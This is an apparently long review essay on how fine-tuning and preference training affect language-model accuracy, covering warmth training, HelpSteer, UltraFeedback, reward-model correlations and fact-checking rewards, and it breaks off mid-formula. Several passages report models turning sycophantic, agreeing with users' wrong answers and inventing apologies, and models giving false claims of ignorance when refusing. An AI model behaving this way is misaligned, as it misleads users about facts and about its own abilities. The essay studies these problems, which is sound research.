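Supervised fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when the examples are meant to change only its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations with people to sound warmer. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The experiment used no raters, reward model or preference pairs.

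The researchers' 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the instructions they gave GPT-4o for rewriting replies. The model had to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings and use "we", while preserving every factual detail. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that it had followed these instructions.

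The warm models made more mistakes on all four factual tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on TriviaQA. On ordinary questions, training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 points, which is less than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's summary. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

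In some of the errors, friendliness seems to have displaced the facts. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one warm model apologised for an earlier mix-up and thanked the user for pointing it out, although the user hadn't pointed out any mix-up. It then named John Swinney, who succeeded Alex Salmond, the leader who had resigned.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any fine-tuning would have caused the same loss of accuracy. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models did about as well as the originals and sometimes better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by rewriting the warm ones, so mistakes introduced in the warm replies would probably have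 carried over to the cold training data. Warmth, or something that accompanies it, therefore seems a more likely cause than factual mistakes in the training examples.

The researchers suspect that warmth and agreement go together in the human text models learn from. People often soften or avoid unwelcome truths to protect a relationship. A model that learns to sound more like a close friend may start to do the same, even if none of its new training examples contains a false statement. Raters who prefer warm answers could also strengthen the association between warmth and agreement.

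Multiple-choice tests can miss a loss of accuracy, as the warm models show. Four of the five scored about as well as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but all five made more errors when they wrote their own answers to factual questions. Most of the models had apparently kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. The TruthfulQA results from Anthropic and from Li and colleagues have the same limitation.

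Warmth isn't the same as helpfulness or ethics, though raters may reward it when judging either one. The experiment also excluded most refusals and "I don't know" replies. If the warm models attempted hard questions that the originals had declined, part of the rise in errors would come from attempting more of those questions. Companies with more elaborate training may be able to avoid the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they did not test this.

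Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, asked whether the side effects of warmth training come from the way researchers build the data. They found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into producing harmful output, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had tested whether their models refused harmful requests and found no weakening. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm replies that calmed the situation, and they report that this helped. Such examples can teach a model that being warm doesn't require giving in. The same approach might help with factual errors, but a model that resists manipulation can still get its facts wrong.

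### Saying "I cannot" when the model can

Training for harmlessness may affect honesty more directly, by teaching models to give false reasons for refusing. Li and colleagues' paper includes an example from Anthropic's data in which a user asks whether morning or night would be better for stealing from a convenience store. The rejected answer discusses security cameras, while the preferred one says that the assistant couldn't say because it isn't familiar with stealing from stores. The rater had good reason to choose the second answer, but training on the pair also rewards a doubtful claim of ignorance.

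In *Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of dishonesty in the internal activity of three models. Two were Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had trained with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the third came from the company Mistral.

They first gave each model a set of true statements, once after instructing it to pretend to be honest and once after instructing it to pretend to be dishonest. The statements were the same both times, so differences in the model's internal activity should reflect the instruction. At each layer of the network, the researchers calculated the main direction in which the activity differed and treated this as the direction of honesty. They then had the model answer new questions and measured how far its activity pointed in that direction.

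The honesty scores were significantly lower when the models responded to harmful questions than to ordinary ones. Scores were lowest near the beginning of the replies, where the models typically refuse. The drop was smaller in the Mistral model, which had not gone through RLHF, and Huang and colleagues infer that the dishonesty may come mainly from RLHF. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only three models and they also differ in their developers and training data.

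Low scores also don't prove that the models were lying. "I cannot help with that" often means "I am not allowed to", which may be true. The direction might also respond to something else that distinguishes the two sets of questions, such as a tense subject or a negative tone. The detector marked some words as dishonest that can't be lies by themselves, including "a" and "bombs".

A second experiment gives more reason for doubt. Huang and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity in the direction of honesty while the models answered. With the direction they had used to detect dishonesty, harmful replies from the smaller Llama 2 model rose from 5% to 22%. The model may have stopped pretending it couldn't answer, but its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 32% to 27%. The Mistral model's accuracy fell from 50% to 45%, and the larger Llama 2 model's rose by only one point. If the direction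 stood for honesty, one would expect more truthful answers, or at least no fewer.

The researchers had better results when they calculated a separate direction for each question by comparing the model's activity under the honest and dishonest instructions. TruthfulQA accuracy rose by 4 to 11 points in all three models, but harmful replies also rose by 6 to 9 points. This is better evidence of a conflict between honesty and harmlessness. It would be more convincing if pushing the model's activity equally hard in a random direction left refusals intact, because disturbing that activity in any direction might weaken the model's safety training.

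Huang and colleagues also identified the 1% of parameters that mattered most for each of three kinds of text: helpful answers, harmless answers and true answers from TruthfulQA. The parameters for helpful and true answers overlapped considerably, but those for harmless answers overlapped very little with either. On this evidence, harmlessness seems more likely than helpfulness to conflict with truth. But the harmless answers came from Anthropic's conversations and the true ones from a question set, so style may explain part of the difference.

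A model can refuse safely without giving a false excuse. "I won't explain how to pick a lock" withholds as much information as "I don't know how to pick a lock", so a developer could ask raters to prefer the first without making the model any more dangerous. But if raters judge only harmlessness, they will score the two refusals equally, and nothing in the reward will discourage the false one.

### Evidence from newer models

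Preference training can also reduce accuracy in models newer than Pythia. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) compared seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters before and after training, and found that ordinary DPO often made them less factual. The hallucination rate rose from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B, from 7.2% to 9.2% in Gemma-2-9B and from 9.8% to 14.2% in Gemma-2-2B.

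The paper attributes the rise in hallucinations to preference training that rewards fluent, confident answers whether or not they are true. That fits what other researchers have found about raters, but the rise alone doesn't show that rewarding confidence caused it. These models are also small compared with the leading commercial ones. Preference training doesn't always have this effect, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues found in cases where users objected to correct answers.

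None of these studies isolates the effect of scoring helpfulness and ethics while leaving accuracy out. Li and colleagues and Anthropic both used data from raters who had been told to consider honesty. The warmth experiment didn't use ratings, and Huang and colleagues compared finished models. The comparison of ordinary DPO with untrained models didn't separate the criteria behind the preferences. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a large current model.

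Such an experiment would need two copies of one model and one set of prompts and answers. Raters would judge the answers for helpfulness and ethics, and a separate group would check the facts. The researchers would train one copy on the helpfulness and ethics ratings alone and the other on those ratings and the fact checks, with the same amount of training. They would then count each copy's false statements and refusals separately in ordinary conversation. The lack of accuracy scores would probably be the cause if only the copy trained without fact checks became less accurate, but not if both became less accurate by the same amount.

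## Does scoring accuracy as a separate attribute change the model?

Researchers at NVIDIA ran a rough version of this experiment for *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). They trained the same model several times, each time leaving out one of the scores that described its training answers. The model did slightly worse on the TruthfulQA benchmark without the correctness score. It did worse still without the score for coherence, complexity or verbosity, so any benefit is hard to attribute to scoring correctness in particular.

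### What the correctness score measured

The HelpSteer dataset contains 37,120 answers written by an NVIDIA model. About 200 trained contractors in the US rated them from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how advanced the language and ideas are) and verbosity. They rated each answer on its own instead of comparing it with another.

NVIDIA told the contractors that a correct answer contains no mistakes or made-up information and covers everything the prompt asks for, so the correctness score mixes accuracy with completeness. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and one answer just repeats the passage's first sentence. That answer adds nothing false, but it scores only 1 out of 4 for correctness.

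Under these guidelines, the apology in the US presidential election example would probably score 0 for correctness, because it doesn't attempt the task. The detailed answer with the wrong numbers would probably score 2, the rating for a mix of correct and incorrect information. Scoring correctness this way would increase the detailed answer's lead over the apology, and would count against the detailed answer only when the alternative was more accurate and reasonably complete.

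The contractors' ratings for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85, out of a maximum of 1. Correctness alone accounts for about 73% of the variation in helpfulness, and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity leaves that figure almost unchanged. Part of the overlap comes from the definitions, since an incomplete answer loses points on both scales.

### Training a model on the scores

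Wang and colleagues used these scores in a method called SteerLM, in which a model learns to imitate answers of varying quality and is given the scores for each one. They did not turn the scores into a reward.

The researchers first trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to predict people's ratings in HelpSteer and in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers rated for qualities such as creativity and humour. They used this model to score the Open Assistant conversations on nine attributes. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B to produce each answer when given the prompt and the answer's scores. When they tested the larger model, they asked for a 4 on every attribute except creativity, humour and toxicity, which they set to 0.

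For example, the 70B model might be trained on a question about elections with a correctness score of 1 and an answer with wrong numbers, then on a similar question with a score of 4 and a correct answer. It could then learn to write a correct answer when asked for a score of 4. This can make a model more accurate without teaching it new facts. But if the smaller model can't distinguish the right number, 538, from the wrong one, 270, it will give both answers the same score, and asking for a 4 could produce either.

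The researchers trained the 70B model without each attribute in turn to see what that attribute contributed. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. They used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, with probability-based scoring. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and they took lower values as a sign of coherence. Grade level is a standard estimate of how many years of US schooling a reader needs to understand the text.

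| Scores left out | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Grade level | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.5613 | 2.876 | 8.658 | 1,192.7 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.5754 | 3.066 | 8.571 | 1,085.6 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.5474 | 3.014 | 8.991 | 1,175.4 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.5381 | 2.973 | 8.265 | 1,170.0 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.5374 | 2.872 | 8.019 | 1,143.1 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.5217 | 3.718 | 8.333 | 1,021.6 |
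| All five from HelpSteer | 6.90 | 0.5393 | 6.138 | 7.945 | 825.4 |
| All four from Open Assistant | 7.36 | 0.5557 | 3.244 | 8.483 | 1,022.4 |
| All nine | 6.29 | 0.4930 | 8.199 | 7.852 | 604.2 |

Leaving out correctness lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.014. Leaving out coherence or complexity lowered it by more than 0.02, and leaving out verbosity lowered it by 0.04. If the model had relied on the correctness score to identify true answers, leaving out correctness should have lowered the TruthfulQA score the most.

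The model's TruthfulQA score improved when Wang and colleagues trained it without helpfulness scores. They conclude that a model can become more correct when developers don't explicitly optimise for helpfulness, and that training on helpfulness alone may therefore make a model less correct than it could be. The second claim doesn't follow from this experiment, because the model trained without helpfulness scores was still trained on correctness scores. To test the claim, they would have needed to train a model on helpfulness without the other four attributes, and they don't report doing that.

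The changes are also too small to support much of a conclusion. The paper gives a single figure for each condition, with no margin of error. With 817 questions, the sampling error on one TruthfulQA score could be as large as 0.017, which is more than the change from leaving out either helpfulness or correctness. Comparisons between models are more precise than this because all the models answered the same questions, but retraining a model could also shift its score.

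The table shows another sign of random variation. The model scored 0.5217 on TruthfulQA without verbosity, but 0.5393 without any of the five HelpSteer attributes. It would be odd if removing four other useful scores made the model more accurate. The attributes might interact in a complicated way, but a bad run seems at least as likely. Repeating each condition with several random seeds would have helped settle this.

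The evidence is stronger that the scores helped as a group. The model scored 0.068 higher on TruthfulQA with all nine attributes than with none. But about two-thirds of that gain remained with only the four Open Assistant attributes (quality, creativity, humour and toxicity). Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on an explicit score for correctness, though volunteers may have considered accuracy when they rated quality.

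The correctness score seems to have mattered more for helpfulness. Without it, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.54 to 6.92, the largest drop from leaving out any one attribute and almost as large as from leaving out all five. This is plausible because MT-Bench includes mathematics and coding questions, where a wrong answer is of little use. The model also wrote at a slightly higher grade level without correctness scores, and Wang and colleagues warn that models could learn to sound sophisticated while getting their facts wrong.

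### What happened in the later HelpSteer releases

NVIDIA's next dataset used answers from stronger models, and at least three annotators rated each answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose to 0.943 across the dataset's 21,362 answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that factual errors mattered more to annotators now that nearly all the answers were coherent. Averaging several people's ratings also removes some random disagreement, which could have raised the correlation even if annotators cared no more about facts than before.

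This time the researchers used the scores as a reward. They trained a reward model to predict all five, then trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 70B with PPO on this sum:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Although correctness had the largest weight, the TruthfulQA score fell from 0.6025 to 0.5629. The researchers also trained the same starting model with DPO on pairs in which the winner was the answer with the higher helpfulness rating. This raised the score to 0.6321, even though they had not used the correctness ratings.

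PPO itself is a more likely cause of the drop than rewarding correctness. When Wang and colleagues gave the DPO model another round of training, using the weighted sum to choose the winners and losers, its TruthfulQA score held steady at 0.6328. They suspect that their PPO prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, so the model drifted and got worse at that format.

The training algorithm may matter as well as the format. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms on five preference datasets and had the trained models answer TruthfulQA questions in their own words. The PPO models scored lower than the DPO models on four of the five datasets. A developer who adds a correctness score and switches to PPO at the same time could therefore easily misjudge the effect of the correctness score.

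The success of DPO on helpfulness ratings is easier to explain because correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so the more helpful answer in a pair is usually also the more correct one. The model therefore learns to prefer correct answers from helpfulness ratings alone, at least where annotators noticed the errors.

A later NVIDIA experiment also found little benefit from separate scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) compared a reward model trained on all five attributes with one trained on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the helpfulness model scored 93.0 and the five-attribute model 92.4. In the reasoning category, which requires choosing correct mathematics and code over incorrect versions, the scores were 95.8 and 95.1. The comparison doesn't isolate correctness, because it removed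 four attributes at once and the two models had different learning rates. But it does show that separate scores weren't essential for recognising errors in mathematics and code.

NVIDIA has since tried to make annotators better at noticing errors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons for which annotators gave an overall preference and a short reason for it. NVIDIA encouraged them to check claims online and forbade them to use language models. It required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. An overall preference from someone who has looked up the number of electors may well contain more information about accuracy than a correctness score from someone who hasn't.

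### Four ratings from GPT-4

The UltraFeedback dataset uses a language model instead of human annotators. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected about 256,000 answers from 17 models and asked GPT-4 to rate them from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- **Instruction following:** whether the answer keeps to the requirements of the prompt.
- **Helpfulness:** whether it is useful and correct.
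- **Truthfulness:** whether it fits the prompt and real-world knowledge without contradicting itself.
- **Honesty:** whether the model knows what it does and doesn't know, and expresses uncertainty accordingly.

Accuracy can affect all of these except perhaps instruction following. Honesty here is closer to calibration than to stating what one believes, since GPT-4 saw only the text of each answer, not the beliefs of the model that wrote it. Cui and colleagues made calibration easier to judge by using questions with reference answers, so that GPT-4 could compare an answer's confidence with whether it was right.

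Averaging the four ratings gives accuracy a fairly large influence on which answer wins. Suppose GPT-4 gives the detailed election answer 5 for instruction following, 4 for helpfulness and 2 each for truthfulness and honesty, an average of 3.25. A shorter correct answer that gets 4, 4, 5 and 5 averages 4.5 and wins. If GPT-4 gave only one overall score, it might detect the same errors, but nothing would require it to check for them.

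UltraFeedback also includes an overall score for each answer, so Ivison and colleagues could compare the two approaches. They used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter open model, on 60,908 pairs, choosing each winner either by the overall score or by the average of the four ratings. They used a version of the dataset that leaves out the original's TruthfulQA questions. The table also shows results for the preference data from Anthropic's 2022 assistant. The TruthfulQA column gives the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative.

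| Preference data | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Reasoning | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 56.6 | 47.8 | 44.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 55.6 | 67.6 | 48.8 | 51.1 |
| UltraFeedback, average of four ratings | 55.3 | 69.3 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 54.7 | 65.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 |

Preference training with the overall score raised TruthfulQA scores by 11 points. Using the average of the separate ratings instead added another 1.7 points, or about 14 questions. The separate ratings improved reasoning and instruction following by about as much as truthfulness, so they may have improved the choice of preferred responses in general. MMLU scores barely changed, which suggests that the models used their knowledge differently without gaining much more of it.

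Even the modest advantage of the four ratings may have another cause. GPT-4 rated the four answers to a prompt together when it scored the separate qualities, but rated each answer on its own when it gave the overall score. Cui and colleagues note that this side-by-side comparison may have made the ratings more consistent. Their reward models showed a similar advantage, predicting people's choices 71.0% of the time when trained on the averaged ratings and 69.9% when trained on the overall score. To isolate the effect of scoring accuracy, Ivison and colleagues would have needed another model trained on the average without truthfulness and honesty, but they did not report one.

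Their result for Anthropic's data may also help explain why Li and colleagues and Bai and colleagues disagree. DPO on that data added 9 points to the TruthfulQA score of a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on other data. This fits the suggestion that Li and colleagues' models became less truthful mainly because they were trained to copy the preferred answers, or because they were small, and not because of the preferences themselves.

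### Do scores with different names measure different things?

A separate correctness score can change training only where it differs from the scores already in use. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so helpfulness accounts for about 89% of the variation in correctness. The other 11% comes partly from answers that are helpful but false, which a developer would want to catch, and partly from noise, because annotators don't always agree about correctness.

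The effect on a reward is easy to calculate if both scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One can then write

correctness = 0.943 × helpfulness + 0.333 × remainder

where the remainder is the part of correctness that has no correlation with helpfulness. If a developer adds the two scores with equal weight, the reward becomes

1.943 × helpfulness + 0.333 × remainder

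The developer has nearly doubled the weight on helpfulness and given the part of correctness that is distinct from helpfulness only about a sixth of that weight. Even a reward based on correctness alone would put almost three times as much weight on helpfulness as on that distinct part.

This can have side effects. If the reward also includes an ethics score that is unrelated to the other two, adding correctness cuts the relative weight of ethics roughly in half, although the developer never changed it. And if helpfulness was the only score before, adding correctness makes the reward almost twice as strong, which has much the same effect as halving β, the price of drifting from the starting model. A developer might then see the model change a lot and credit the correctness score, when the same change would have followed from rewarding helpfulness more strongly. (How developers should choose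 the weights is a separate problem.)

A strong correlation between helpfulness and correctness scores isn't necessarily bad, since annotators may have found the errors and marked false answers down on both scales. But if they gave high correctness scores to answers they liked, as crowdworkers seem to have done in Hosking and colleagues' study, the correctness scores repeat the mistakes in the helpfulness scores. Labeling accuracy by checking each claim against evidence could avoid this problem, because the checkers don't need to know how helpful the answer is.

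Reward models can blur the distinctions further. ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, gives each answer 19 scores. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that ArmoRM's developers used ratings from eight datasets to fit a linear formula for each score, with an existing model's internal features as the inputs. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) traces the helpfulness score to the HelpSteer dataset and the honesty score to UltraFeedback. The helpfulness score therefore reflects human ratings and the honesty score reflects GPT-4's, but both are calculated from the same features.

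In an informal analysis that was not peer reviewed, ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 across 1,600 answers from Anthropic's preference data, and its safety and honesty scores had a rank correlation of 0.86. The second figure is less certain because some of the names in the analysis don't match the objectives listed in ArmoRM's public release. The formulas for the scores weight quite different combinations of features, so the scores probably rise and fall together because the features do. For example, well-organised answers also tend to be complete and correct.

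If safety and honesty scores overlap this much, rewarding honesty separately may do little to discourage false excuses. An honesty score that mostly follows safety would probably be high for the reply in Anthropic's data where the assistant claimed to be unfamiliar with stealing from stores.

Developers can test a score on pairs of answers that differ mainly in the quality it should measure. The same informal analysis used pairs from HelpSteer2 in which people's ratings differed by at least two points on one attribute and by no more than one point on the others. ArmoRM's verbosity score was higher for the more verbose answer in 95% of pairs, but its correctness score was higher for the more correct answer in only 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap is unsurprising because a reward model can measure length from the text alone but needs outside knowledge to recognise many factual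 errors. For a stricter test, developers could take one answer about elections and change only the number of electors.

### Truthfulness labels and political lean

Training a reward model only on truth labels avoids mixing accuracy with helpfulness, but the model may still learn something other than truth. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then used them to score political opinions. The models usually gave higher scores to left-leaning opinions.

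The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia separately on each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They then tested the models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5. The two statements in each pair were on the same topic and similar in style and length. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size.

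Political claims in the training data probably don't explain the reward models' left lean. The researchers found such claims in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and they removed what they found before training. They also tested whether the true statements resembled left-leaning ones in style. For instance, if words such as "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to any statement containing those words. The researchers trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, but not consistently on the other datasets, so style doesn't explain most of the result.

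Some political statements include factual claims, and a truthful reward model should score false claims lower whichever side makes them. This could explain part of the left lean on topics such as climate change. The explanation is less convincing for labour unions, where the models trained on truthfulness data leaned furthest left, because disagreements about unions often concern values as well as facts. The models also did not favour the left on every topic, since they preferred right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty.

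Fulay and colleagues do not establish the cause. The models may have already learned to associate certain political views with sources that state facts carefully, and training on truthfulness may have strengthened that association. Or GPT-3.5 may have written more persuasive statements for one side. The researchers tested only reward models and did not check whether a language model trained on these rewards would express more left-leaning views. A developer who plans to reward truthfulness could run the same kind of matched statements through the reward model before using it to train a language model, while the labels are still easy to correct.

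## Do rewards based on fact-checking make models more factual?

People who rate an answer for correctness usually give the whole answer one score, and liking the answer can affect that score. A program can instead split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, and reward the model for the share of claims that the evidence supports. Several research teams have trained models with such rewards and reported far fewer false statements. But when another team tried to reproduce five of these methods, most of the gains were smaller or absent.

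### From claims to a reward

Most of these rewards build on FActScore's measure of factual precision. A language model breaks an answer into short claims, a search tool finds passages about each claim, and another language model checks whether the passages support it. If the passages support S of the answer's T claims, the answer's precision is S/T.

People could also do the checking, but the FActScore paper estimated that this would cost about $4 per answer. VeriScore, a later program that checks claims with Google searches, took about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cut this to less than five seconds by running many of the steps in parallel. At that speed, a developer can check new answers during reinforcement learning instead of only labelling a fixed set beforehand.

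Because a model can raise its precision by saying less, some methods add a recall score, min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims a good answer should contain, and combine the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When K is 20, the detailed answer about US elections, with four correct claims out of seven, scores 0.30 despite its wrong numbers, while a single correct sentence scores 0.10. When K is 1, the single sentence scores higher, 1.0 to 0.73. K determines how many errors a model can make in exchange for extra true claims, and developers can't find the right K by fact-checking.

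### How ordinary training adds false claims

Checking claims can also help show at which stage of training false statements increase. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write short biographies, where most claims can be checked against Wikipedia. They trained it on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183. Some of the training biographies came from the model itself, and others came from the same model with a search tool, which raised its precision from 39.1% to 55.4%.

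| Training | Factual precision | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Supervised, on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised, on biographies written with search | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, the model's more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with search over the model's own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

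Training on the more accurate biographies made the model less accurate. The effect was small in supervised fine-tuning but large in preference training, where false claims rose by more than half compared with the pre-trained model. The preferred biographies in the training pairs were on average much more accurate than the rejected ones, so bad labels can't explain the result.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the biographies written with search contained facts the model didn't know. A model trained on such text may learn to supply similar details whether or not it knows them. The biographies could also have differed in other ways, such as style, so the experiment doesn't prove this explanation. But it does show that developers can score accuracy correctly and still make a model less accurate, because the result also depends on who wrote the accurate answers.

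The team found a similar problem in standard training with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people, then used DPO on pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model had ranked by how well they followed instructions. The table shows the results for biographies and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each model to the one with standard training. The judge compared answers to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions.

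| Training | Factual precision | True claims | False claims | Preferred to standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, with five examples in the prompt | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Supervised, on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Supervised, then ordinary preference pairs (standard) | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Supervised, then factuality pairs only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
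| Supervised, then both kinds of pairs | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| FLAME, with changes to both stages | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Ordinary preference training made the average biography longer, adding 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, so about 70% of the extra claims were false. The judge still strongly preferred the resulting model to the one that had only supervised training. Precision fell on biographies but rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on the AlpacaEval instructions that called for facts.

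### Adding accuracy to preference data

FLAME first separates prompts that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual prompts, the supervised stage uses answers written by the pre-trained model instead of by people, so the model doesn't have to imitate facts it never learned. In the preference stage, the model writes several answers to each factual prompt, and a claim checker pairs the answer with the highest precision with the one with the lowest. Training uses these factuality pairs alongside the ordinary preference pairs. Lin and colleagues discard a factuality pair if its answers differ by more than half a point in instruction following, on a scale from 1 to 5, so that the pair mainly teaches accuracy.

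The most useful comparison in the table is between the model trained on ordinary pairs alone and the model trained on both kinds of pairs, because they had the same starting point and the same ordinary training data. Adding the factuality pairs removed almost five false claims per biography and less than one true claim, and the judge rated the model about as highly as before. This is fairly direct evidence that scoring accuracy separately can reduce false statements. However, the extra pairs also meant extra training, and the claim checker used in training resembled the one used in testing.

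Training on factuality pairs alone raised precision further but made the model less helpful. Full FLAME did better on both precision and helpfulness, although its biographies still had about twice as many false claims as the pre-trained model's. Its precision had returned part of the way to the original level, while its answers were much longer.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* corrects ordinary preference pairs instead of adding new ones. Its method, F-DPO, uses GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer is not factual and the rejected one is, F-DPO swaps them. Pairs whose answers have the same label stay as they were, so raters' other preferences still count.

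F-DPO also gives more weight to pairs in which only the winner is factual. In ordinary DPO, a pair has little further effect once the model favours the winner by a wide enough margin, m. F-DPO subtracts a constant λ from that margin, so the loss for these pairs becomes

−log sigmoid(β × (m − λ))

The main experiments set λ to 100. If β is 0.1 and m has reached 50, the pair has less than 1% of its maximum effect on training in ordinary DPO but more than 99% in F-DPO. F-DPO therefore keeps training the model to favor the factual answer over the false one long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped.

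The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini gave it less than 5 out of 10 for factuality. F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate in six of the seven models, for example from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 7.2% to 0.8% in Qwen2.5-14B. In the seventh, Gemma-2-2B, the rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, though F-DPO still did better than ordinary DPO.

Swapping the mislabelled pairs without the extra margin is a narrower test of whether accuracy labels matter. The researchers tried this on five models, and all of them hallucinated less than with ordinary DPO. The hallucination rate fell from 23.8% to 17.6% in Qwen2-7B, for example, but only from 30.2% to 28.0% in Qwen3-8B. However, most of the largest improvement came from the extra margin.

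GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may have learned whatever earns high scores from that grader. Its factuality scores also reflect more than accuracy. It gave an answer about arranging a secret divorce 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer encouraged illegal and unethical behaviour. A model could therefore lower its measured hallucination rate by refusing more harmful requests. The researchers report a correlation of 0.8 between the grader's scores and human judgements on a sample of answers, which is reassuring but doesn't remove this problem.

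The improvements were much smaller on AlpacaEval, where the models already made few errors. Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate barely changed, from 0.9% to 0.8%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Results were more encouraging on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which doesn't need GPT-4o-mini as a grader. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

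Developers can also label individual sentences. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses KTO, which trains on single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs of answers. An answer is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and a sentence is good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. A long answer with one false sentence can therefore earn credit for the rest. Huang and Chen trained the model in three rounds and collected new answers from it before each one.

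FactAlign raised the F1 score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 61.7 to 86.5, but precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Claims per answer doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, so the average answer contained roughly 28 unsupported claims instead of 15. This may be an improvement for someone who wants as much information as possible, but it might not be for a reader who can't tell which claims are wrong. The result for Llama-3-8B was better, since precision rose from 71.9% to 78.5% with only a few more claims.

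Huang and Chen also tested what the factuality data contributed. After one round of training on general preference data alone, the Gemma model's precision was 69.9%, well below where it started. With the factuality data included, it was 78.4%. Training on the factuality data alone did worst, at 65.7%, because the model often repeated itself. As with FLAME, accuracy improved most usefully when developers scored it alongside other qualities.

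### What happens when relevance goes unscored

Chen and colleagues used claim-checking as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They focused on models that reason before answering, because existing ones made more unsupported claims than similar models without long reasoning. Across six test sets, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because training on mathematics and code did not address factuality.

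Their reward for an answer in the correct format is

S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

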